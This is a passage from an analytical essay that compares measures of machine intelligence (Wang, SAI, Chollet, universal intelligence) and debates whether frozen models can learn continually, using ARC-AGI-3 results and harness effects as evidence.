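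Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, turned this into a proposal for testing. Wang defines a system's skill, S(t), as how well it solves problems at time *t*, and its intelligence, S′(t), as the rate at which that skill is changing. An ordinary program's skill is constant, so its intelligence is zero. In most machine learning, skill rises during training and then levels off. A system that is adaptive in Wang's sense keeps improving at a roughly constant rate.

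This also explains why a single test can work tolerably well for people. Wang argues that people start life with fairly similar abilities, so whoever scores higher at a given age has probably learned faster. Computer systems can start at any level of ability, so a single high score does not show whether a system has improved. Wang therefore recommends dynamic testing, which measures how a score rises over time.

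However, a system can't keep improving at a constant rate on a test with a maximum score. As its score approaches the maximum, S′ has to fall towards zero even if the system learns as well as before, so S′ is informative only while the system still has room to improve.

### SAI and the speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues also measure intelligence by a rate: the speed with which a system acquires new skills and learns new tasks. Their goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is AI that can adapt until it exceeds humans at any task humans can do, and that can adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they refuse to call it general and do not want to measure progress against people.

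Goldfeder and colleagues see the metric as a major advantage, arguing that any definition based on learning comes with an obvious measure, while one based on performance needs an ever-growing list of benchmarks. But "speed" has no meaning until someone chooses a unit. Suppose two systems learn to code a firm's invoices equally well. The first needs 10 examples and six hours of computing, and the second needs 1,000 examples and ten minutes. If a bookkeeper has to prepare the examples, at two minutes each, the first system is ready after 6 hours 20 minutes and the second after 33 and a half hours. If the examples are already in the firm's files, the first takes six hours and the second takes ten minutes. In both cases, the first system is more efficient if we count examples, and the second if we count computation. Goldfeder and colleagues refer to learning under realistic resource constraints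 but do not say which resources to count.

The metric also needs a performance level at which a task counts as learned. For human tasks, the definition requires the system to exceed humans, but it does not specify whether that means an average person or the world's best. This requirement also makes human performance a reference point again, although Goldfeder and colleagues argue against benchmarking progress on it. Tasks beyond human reach have no human level to exceed, so someone would have to choose a threshold for them.

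Finally, someone has to decide which tasks have utility. Goldfeder and colleagues added this condition to exclude an unlimited number of useless tasks. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions of utility, but leave the choice open because they consider it largely separate from their argument. The choice still affects the metric. If one system learns chemistry quickly and law slowly, and another does the reverse, which one is the faster learner overall depends on how much weight each subject gets. Breadth scores have the same problem. Testing for SAI would also require a list of tasks, or at least a sample from one, and Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's definition for much the same requirement.

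### When a fast learner overtakes

Suppose system A scores 0.7 on every attempt at a task. System B scores 0.3 on its first attempt and gains 0.15 with each further attempt until it reaches 0.9, where it stays.

| Attempt | A's score | B's score | A's running total | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.35 |
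| 4 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

A is well ahead on first attempts. B does better on each attempt from the fourth onward, but because of its poor start, its total passes A's only at the eighth, by 5.7 to 5.6. A is therefore the better choice for someone who needs the task done three times, and B for someone who needs it done every day for a year.

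How long the task stays the same matters as much as how often it comes up. If the task changes after every five attempts and B has to start again from 0.3 each time, A earns 3.5 per round and B earns 3.0, so B never catches up. If the task changes after every ten, A earns 7.0 per round and B earns 7.5. This is a rough numerical illustration of Wang's point that adaptation is worthwhile only where change is slow enough.

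The required score can also reverse the ranking. A reaches 0.6 on its first attempt and B on its third, but B reaches 0.8 on its fifth and A never does. Wang's rate is higher for B while B is improving, but from the fifth attempt it is zero for both systems, even though B is now better. Reporting the whole sequence of scores would be more useful than reporting any one of these figures, because readers could compare the systems using the number of attempts they can allow and the score they need.

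### Are the two kinds of measure rivals?

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), a survey by Legg and Hutter, includes definitions of both kinds. One defines intelligence as doing well at a broad range of tasks, and another, from the AI researcher Roger Schank, as "getting better over time". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) treats maximising reward, adapting to an environment and learning efficiently as three separate candidates, and prefers a fourth, based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. In practice, though, the best-developed measures of generality and adaptation each include a good deal of the other.

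Universal intelligence also rewards learning, as the game of alternating buttons showed, because it counts total reward. If an environment gave A and B their scores on eight attempts as rewards, scaled so that the total stayed below 1, B's total would be higher than A's only because B learned.

Chollet's formula gives some credit for breadth because it averages over many tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) goes further and argues that on Chollet's definition a more intelligent system is also more general, since it can acquire a broader range of skills. Whether the formula supports this depends on which tasks are averaged. Suppose a narrow system can learn only two tasks out of ten and earns 0.5 on each, while a broad system can learn all ten and earns 0.3 on each. Over all ten tasks, the narrow system averages 0.1 and the broad one 0.3. But Chollet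 formally defines a system's scope as the valued tasks that this particular system can learn. Over its own two tasks, the narrow system averages 0.5 and scores higher than the broad one. The formula therefore rewards breadth only if the evaluator uses the same list of tasks for every system. Chollet does ask for a shared list when systems are compared, but every system must be able to learn all the tasks on it, which would exclude the narrow system from a test on all ten.

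*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) combines both ideas. It defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system, within limits of energy, time and memory, to acquire and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments. The definition shows that the ideas are compatible, but it has no rule for comparing a system that knows more with one that learns faster.

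The first difference between the measures is how they treat prior knowledge. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on every attempt at a task because its developers built in the solution, and another scores zero on its first attempt and 0.9 from then on. Universal intelligence ranks the first system slightly higher, while Chollet's formula gives the first system almost no credit. Universal intelligence has the right order for someone buying a system to do that task, but the second system's improvement is better evidence than the first system's high score for predicting performance on a task that neither developer has thought of.

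The other difference is whether to count the resources a system uses to learn. Legg and Hutter rejected resource limits as either superfluous or wrong, because people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang replied that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best. A slow learner does score lower on universal intelligence, because it misses reward while making mistakes. But the measure ignores computation between moves, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves at once.

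| Measure | Knowledge the system starts with | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Counts in full | Reward missed while learning |
| Chollet's formula | Discounted | Relevant information received, including anything that needs repeating |
| Wang's rate of improvement | Counts only if it speeds up improvement | Time |
| SAI | Counts if it speeds up learning | Time, examples or computation, depending on the unit chosen |

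SAI resembles Chollet's definition, but on this point it is closer to universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to acquire generic knowledge first because it helps them learn specific tasks later, and their metric does not discount that advantage. A language model may learn a firm's invoice codes from three examples partly because its training data included a lot of bookkeeping. The SAI metric would rate it a fast learner, while Chollet's formula would treat much of its bookkeeping knowledge as skill its developers had supplied through training data.

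## Whether a fixed model can ever be general enough

If wide enough training let a frozen model pick up everything as readily as it picks up a firm's invoice codes, McDonald's complaint would be much weaker. Some researchers think this is impossible, either because the world is too large for any fixed model or because nothing finite can be general at all. Others, including the head of a leading AI company, think models may already be most of the way to that level of generality.

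### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis is the claim by Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed that the world is far bigger than any agent in it. Sutton shared a Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises a talk in which Javed claimed that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent is too small to represent the best way of acting. In 2026 the two discussed their new company, Oak Lab, on an investor's podcast (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*), where they argued that an agent must therefore constantly update its approximations.

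A bigger agent would not remove the problem entirely. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, an institute that studies the theory of AI agents, points out that an agent is part of its world, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent. That model alone would be as big as the whole agent.

A rough model has to keep changing even if the world stays the same, because different parts of the world matter at different times. Imagine a delivery driver who can remember only ten streets. If she had to choose ten for life, she should pick the busiest in the city. But if she works in a different district each week, she will do better to learn ten local streets every Monday and forget last week's. Researchers call this tracking. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation in terms of a small agent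 in a big world, where the agent has to take in, keep and throw out the right information.

Tracking a changing signal can greatly reduce prediction error. For example, consider an agent that guesses the next value of a signal that is +1 for 100 steps, then −1 for 100 steps, and so on. If the agent must always make the same guess, its best choice is 0. It is then off by 1 every time, so its mean squared error (the average of its squared errors) is 1. A second agent moves its guess halfway to each value it sees. Its guess is almost exactly right just before a switch, so after the switch it is off by about 2, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. The squares of these errors, 4 + 1 + 0.25 + …, add up to about 5.33, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.053 over the 100 steps.

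### Memory instead of new weights

The second agent's rule, "move halfway to what you just saw", never changes, though. Only one stored number does. The agent can be described in two ways, and its errors are the same under both. An engineer could call the number a weight and the rule a training algorithm, and say that the agent never stops learning, or call the number a memory that a frozen program reads and updates.

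Other frozen rules do even better on this signal. The table also shows their errors if the interval between switches drops from 100 steps to 60, measured after each rule has settled.

| Fixed rule | What it stores | Error, switches every 100 steps | Error, switches every 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Move halfway to each new value | One number | 0.053 | 0.089 |
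| Repeat the last value | One value | 0.04 | 0.067 |
| Guess the opposite of the value 100 steps ago | 100 values | 0 | 2.67 |
| Expect the next switch after the same gap as the last one | The last value, the last gap and a count | 0 | 0 |

The fourth rule makes no errors on the original signal. On the faster signal, it is wrong for the first 40 steps after every switch and makes more errors overall than the agent that always guesses 0. The last rule works on both signals because its designer allowed for a change in the gap between switches, but it would make errors on a signal whose gaps alternated between 60 and 100.

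The example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Sutton and Javed's. An agent too small for its world has to keep changing something, but changing its memory can be enough. How well a fixed rule then works depends on whether its design or training data covered the kind of change it encounters. Updating the weights doesn't remove that condition, because the update procedure is also a rule chosen in advance.

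Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to improve on earlier arguments with a theorem. They treat the agent as part of the computation that runs its world. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares that change according to their neighbours. The grid can in principle run any program, but an agent made from a finite patch of it has a finite number of internal states, so there are behaviours it can't produce, however large the patch.

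They then give the agent a goal, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K is the length of the shortest program, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. K(future) is the number of bits needed to describe what the agent will see and do over some period, and K(future | past) is the number needed given a record of everything so far. If an agent's future would take 1,000 bits to describe without the record but only 200 with it, the agent scores the difference, 800. An agent that always presses the same button scores close to zero, because its future takes hardly any bits to describe even without the record. An agent that presses buttons at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help describe its future.

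Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K), so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They measure interactivity as how much lower the error is for a predictor that keeps learning than for one frozen at the present moment. They prove that if an agent trying to maximize interactivity stops learning, it does worse than it could have, whatever its size.

The goal nearly guarantees that result. Once the predictor stops learning, the comparison is between a frozen predictor and itself, so the difference is zero. An agent with a different goal, such as paying the same 40 suppliers on the first of every month, might lose nothing if it stopped learning. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative.

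The theorem also gives no reason to prefer learning in the weights to storing memories. In the paper's formal model, an agent has an internal state and a fixed rule for updating it. The paper suggests thinking of the state as a network's weights, but a frozen model that adds each day's events to a file of notes also fits the definition. The paper's experiment even gives some reason to worry about learning in the weights. It trained networks to produce actions that a predictor could anticipate only by continually updating itself. Deep linear networks, a simplified kind, kept doing this, and larger ones did it better. Nonlinear networks, which are closer to the ones in practical use, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

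### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues claim more broadly that no system could be good at everything, whether or not it keeps learning. They rely on the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. In the version for learning, every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

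This is easy to check by hand. Suppose a system has examined a large pile of invoices for fraud and has two left. Each is either fraudulent or legitimate, so there are four possible pairs of answers, and nothing in the first pile logically rules out any of them. The table shows how many answers each of two systems gets right for each pair.

| True answers | System that guesses yes, yes | System that guesses yes, no |
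|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 |
| No, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two possible pairs of guesses also average 1, so a system does no better than a coin toss, however much it learned from the earlier invoices.

Learning during the test doesn't help. A system that sees the first answer before guessing the second can copy it, which is right for yes-yes and no-no, or guess the opposite, which is right for yes-no and no-yes. Each policy is right for half the pairs. But if the firm's invoices come in batches, so that the two answers match nine times out of ten, copying is right 90% of the time and guessing the opposite 10%. The theorem therefore limits fast learners and broad performers equally, and both escape the limit by working in a world that has regularities.

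The real world has patterns, but counting all possible problems equally gives nearly all the weight to noise. For example, 20 unseen yes/no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. The vast majority have no pattern to find, and nobody wants a machine that does well on those.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that any definition covering everything computable is infeasible. Legg and Hutter's definition does cover everything computable, but it gives simple environments more weight, and under those weights some agents are better than others. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out every definition with an unlimited list of tasks.

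Goldfeder and colleagues restate the point in terms of energy, though this is a separate argument. They say that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, which is not true of addition on a pocket calculator. An eight-digit calculator can be given about ten quadrillion different additions, and its makers did not have to prepare it for each one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share some structure. The argument is stronger when tasks have little in common, and in those cases it is part of the engineering case for specialists.

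SAI avoids these difficulties by restricting the tasks to what people can do, plus anything else with utility. That is sensible, but a defender of generality could restrict them too. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this option. In their table of failed definitions, they mark those that cover everything as "not feasible", and most of those that cover only human or economically valuable tasks as "not consistent", because a restricted definition isn't truly general. No definition of general intelligence could meet both demands, and SAI meets them mainly because it isn't called general. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the name of a whole field's goal matters, and that believing people to be general has led researchers to aim at copying people, which they consider far too limited. That is a fair reason to choose another name, but it doesn't show that a system with a very wide range is impossible.

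### Are people general?

If people aren't general, they can't be proof that general intelligence exists. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people aren't general, and their main example is chess. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player ever, so his play is about the best that human adaptation to chess has achieved, yet it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and that people in general are bad at it. They say evolution equipped us to survive in the physical world, not to play chess.

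LeCun had put it more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that playing chess well requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and that people have neither the speed nor the memory to do this. He also complained that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, which is specialised.

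Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and cited the no free lunch theorem. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models roughly qualify, since both are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. On chess, he was more impressed that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

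Goldfeder and colleagues answer both in their paper. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

No computer program could meet Hassabis's standard if it is taken literally. For any program that predicts the next term in a series of yeses and noes from the terms before it, there is a series in which each term is the opposite of what the program predicts. That series is computable because the program is, and the program will get every term wrong however long it practises. On a looser reading, a general system is one that can carry out any procedure it is taught. People can do that with enough paper, but so can a 1980s home computer with enough disks, so this ability is a poor guide to how intelligent either of them is.

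The rejoinder about finite resources is correct, but it applies to every system that anyone could build. Writing down an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for each combination of 300 yes/no inputs takes a table with 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People can't learn most such rules, and a system that met the definition of SAI couldn't either.

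Chess also supports a weaker conclusion than LeCun and Goldfeder's group draw from it. It shows that people can learn the game but that their best play is poor by a machine's standards. It doesn't show how many tasks people can learn, and they have learned law, Sanskrit and the violin with brains that evolved for none of them. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

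*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a reply to LeCun, objects that he wins the argument by widening the comparison to all possible problems in all possible universes. It adds that people extend their abilities with proofs, symbols and tools. For example, people have written chess programs that play better than Carlsen. Whether that counts as human adaptation depends on whether tools count as part of the system. Hendrycks's and Burnell's groups disagree on the same question about a model's harness.

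Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general", which Hassabis applies to human intelligence and LeCun doesn't. Nobody involved denies that machines play better chess than people, that finite systems have to specialise to some extent, or that people learn things their ancestors never needed. The two may also have similar views of intelligence. In 2026 LeCun endorsed a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that defines intelligence as what you do when you don't know (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*). In his reply, Hassabis also defined generality by what a system can learn.

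Researchers also disagree on the factual question of whether the methods behind today's language models lead to systems that learn as well as people do. LeCun thinks they won't, because the real world is too complicated to capture by cutting it into tokens, the small chunks in which a language model handles text. Adam Brown, a DeepMind researcher, argued against LeCun in an earlier debate that predicting the next token at massive scale produces complex abilities that nobody programmed. Neither Carlsen's rating nor the theory of Turing machines helps decide which of them is right. Hassabis himself described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI a month after the exchange, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Fortune (2026).

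### More training and longer contexts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about the present approach. In August 2025 he said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in early 2026. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Both remarks are compatible with a solution that changes the model's weights.

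In February 2026 Amodei went further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who considers the lack of continual learning a huge obstacle. According to notes on the interview, *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, he thinks broad training and contexts of a million tokens already cover most of what people mean by learning on the job. This view has some merit, since an experienced accountant who joins a new firm has much less to learn than a school-leaver does. Similarly, the more a model knows when it is deployed, the less it has to learn afterwards, and the more likely the rest will fit in its context.

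Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar case in stronger terms, writing that if developers just keep scaling up their systems, they will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to flight. Engineers built aeroplanes without working out how to flap wings, and frozen weights with large contexts and good retrieval might likewise do the job of human memory without working like it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claimed more modestly that models stuck at roughly the level of early 2026, with no continual learning, would still transform the world.

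How much a frozen model can learn this way depends on how much space its context has for notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model with a context of 1 million tokens. Each task needs about half of that, which leaves 500,000 tokens for notes, or roughly six novels' worth. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the model does ten tasks a day, the notes fill the space in 50 days. By then, the essay suggests, the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. But it concedes that on this scheme, only new models bring real gains in intelligence.

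Without a new model, the old one could compress the notes itself. Cutting them to a tenth of their length would free enough space for another 45 days. But the next compression would reduce the notes from the first 50 days, originally 500,000 tokens, to about 5,000. The model can continue like this indefinitely, as long as it is good at choosing what to discard. Kumar and colleagues' small agent has the same problem, except that here the file of notes is too small for the world, rather than the agent.

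Longer contexts would postpone this. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimated that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold each year. It described extremely long contexts as one route to continual learning, but warned that they could be prohibitively slow and expensive without much better hardware and algorithms. The longest contexts did not keep growing at that rate. Transformer's article put those of early 2026 at around 1 to 2 million tokens, while Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take about 2 million, which one more year of thirtyfold growth would have raised to 60 million.

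Space is one difficulty, and *In-context learning presupposes context engineering* raises another, that Amodei's argument assumes the right knowledge is already in the context. Before the model reads anything, something has to decide what is relevant, find it and load it. This may be simple with six novels' worth of notes on one firm, since the model can read them all. With ten years of records it becomes a large part of the problem, and a model can't look up a note if nothing in its context suggests that the note exists.

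How well a fixed model can learn from notes also depends on what it has to learn. Any competent model can act on a short note that the landlord answers only text messages. An entirely new field of science would be much harder to learn this way, because in-context learning builds on training, which would have included little that resembled the new field. Amodei's argument is about learning a job, which draws mostly on existing knowledge, and it is much weaker for a subject that nobody has written about yet.

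Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that continual learning is important. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that to learn at a human level, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is facing, and take in new information without overwriting old memories. The last requirement is hard for systems that change their weights, but a frozen model with a file of notes mostly avoids the problem. The first two are hard for both.

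Shibhansh Dohare, who also works on continual learning, made the different objection that people who write about AI online tend to think only of language models. A robot may encounter orders of magnitude more new information than a text-only system. Ten thousand tokens of notes a day may be plenty for an office, but for a robot learning its way around a building site, those notes would have to summarise hours of video and how hard it had to push each door.

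## Testing adaptation in unfamiliar environments: ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's first ARC test, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on it that December, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Within a year OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

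The foundation doubts that models did all of this by reasoning on the spot. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours (3 is green, 6 is magenta), although nothing in its prompt mentioned ARC or the colour code. Puzzles that show everything at once also can't test whether a system knows how to find things out. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore replaces the puzzles with 135 small games that the player has to learn by playing.

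### Learning a game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, and the game waits for each move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. ARC Prize tells a model little more than that it is playing a game and should win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and they rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and bump into each other. The designers also checked that the games differed enough, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

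ARC Prize wants to test four abilities: exploring, modelling how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out a way to reach it. An invented game shows how they fit together. The first screen has a small blue square, a yellow patch and, beyond a gap in a wall, a yellow outline the same size as the square. The player explores by pressing each of the five keys once, which uses five actions. Four keys move the square and the fifth does nothing. The outline looks like a destination, so the player moves the square there, but nothing happens. The player then moves the square back to the patch, which turns the square yellow. When the yellow square reaches the outline, the level ends.

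The player now has a simple world model, in which keys move the square and patches recolour it. It also guesses that the goal is to bring a square of the right colour to the outline. The second level has a blue patch in the gap and a longer way round the wall. A player that has understood patches will plan the longer route at once. One that only memorised "touch yellow, then go to the outline" will go through the gap, arrive blue, and have to work out why the level didn't end.

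The designers make the first level easy on purpose, and accept that a player may finish it by luck. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize scores action efficiency, which means how few actions a player needs compared with people. Actions stand in for the experience in Chollet's formula, so a model can think for an hour between moves at no cost to its score, but pressing a key at random is expensive. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the player takes *a*, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels also carry more weight. With these invented figures for a five-level game, the player scores 52%:

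| Level | Human baseline | Player's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0% | 5 |

This player loses only five points for the slow first level, so players can explore early on with little penalty. The player loses 33 points for not finishing the last level. Beating the baseline adds a small bonus, which can offset a slow level elsewhere but not an unfinished one.

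The baseline comes from 486 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, without instructions. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among those who finished it. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline describes a typical successful player and is a higher standard than a typical person would meet. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores.

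### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 got 0.10%. The scores were this low mainly because the models left most levels unfinished, counted by weight. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, and a level finished at that limit still earns 4%, so Opus 4.6 finished at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

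The first explanations for the low scores focused on the models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that ARC Prize had reviewed 160 runs by two slightly later models, which also scored under 1%, and found three systematic patterns of error. In July, OpenAI found that the harness caused much of the problem. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the private games. After each move, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning behind it. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that had led to those moves, so it had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

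The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the first screens of a level from its history before reaching the end.

OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

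This may not have been a fair way to take the test, since people can raise scores greatly by building a harness around particular games. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, later reached 99% on the public games using Claude models, without changing the models' weights. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and check the program's predictions against what happens. They also reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result. ARC Prize does not treat public scores as evidence of progress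 towards AGI, because a harness's designers can study those games beforehand.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to everyone who uses a company's models. This distinction seems reasonable, since OpenAI did not design compaction to win these games and customers already use it for ordinary work.

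ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from its Standard harness and one from its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*). With the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the foundation's December announcement.

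| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(Zvi Mowshowitz had put Fable 5.2's standard score at 79% in November.)

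Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which headlines compared, came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still an enormous gain. The harness can also change which model looks best. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when both rely on their own notes, but trails it slightly when both keep their reasoning. The standard score is the better measure of how well a model decides what is worth writing down, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get.

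### How Astra learned the games

Using the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once leading models have worked out the rules, they usually play about as efficiently as people, or more so. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

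The comparison probably makes Astra look somewhat better than it is. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they finished, with nothing extra for using fewer actions, and each session lasted 90 minutes. Testers could often save time by pressing a key to see what happened instead of thinking it through. OpenAI says that models aren't told how they will be scored either, but a model can do a lot of thinking between moves. People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 if they won.

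Astra's notes show some of how it learned. In a game that ARC Prize calls s5i5, the player rotates mechanisms and changes their length. Astra invented a shorthand for this. An entry such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists three changes in order, and 8 and 10 stand for the mechanisms' colours. Other entries recorded which way a central hub was facing and where to click to make each change. In another game, Astra wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

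ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code, which the human testers could not. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for fighting guards and one that predicted where patrols would go. It used another program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The player in the invented game does the same on a smaller scale when it reaches the outline with a blue square and has to correct its idea of the rules.

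None of this required new weights. The clearest case is the agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). It uses a freely available Chinese model, runs on a single graphics processor with no internet connection, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. While playing, it learns only through its context and its own files, where it stores confirmed rules, ideas it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. Frieder prepared the system for the competition, including some training on recordings of earlier play, so its score is weaker evidence than Astra's of how well a general-purpose model copes with the unexpected. But the agent learned the rules of the test games without having its weights trained on those games.

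This is a serious problem for McDonald's claim that models can't learn from the new things they encounter after training. A broadly trained model can work out the rules of a game nobody has described to it and use them on the next level, as long as the harness lets it keep what it has found. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with private reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Keeping earlier work therefore improved its score more than thinking harder about each move did.

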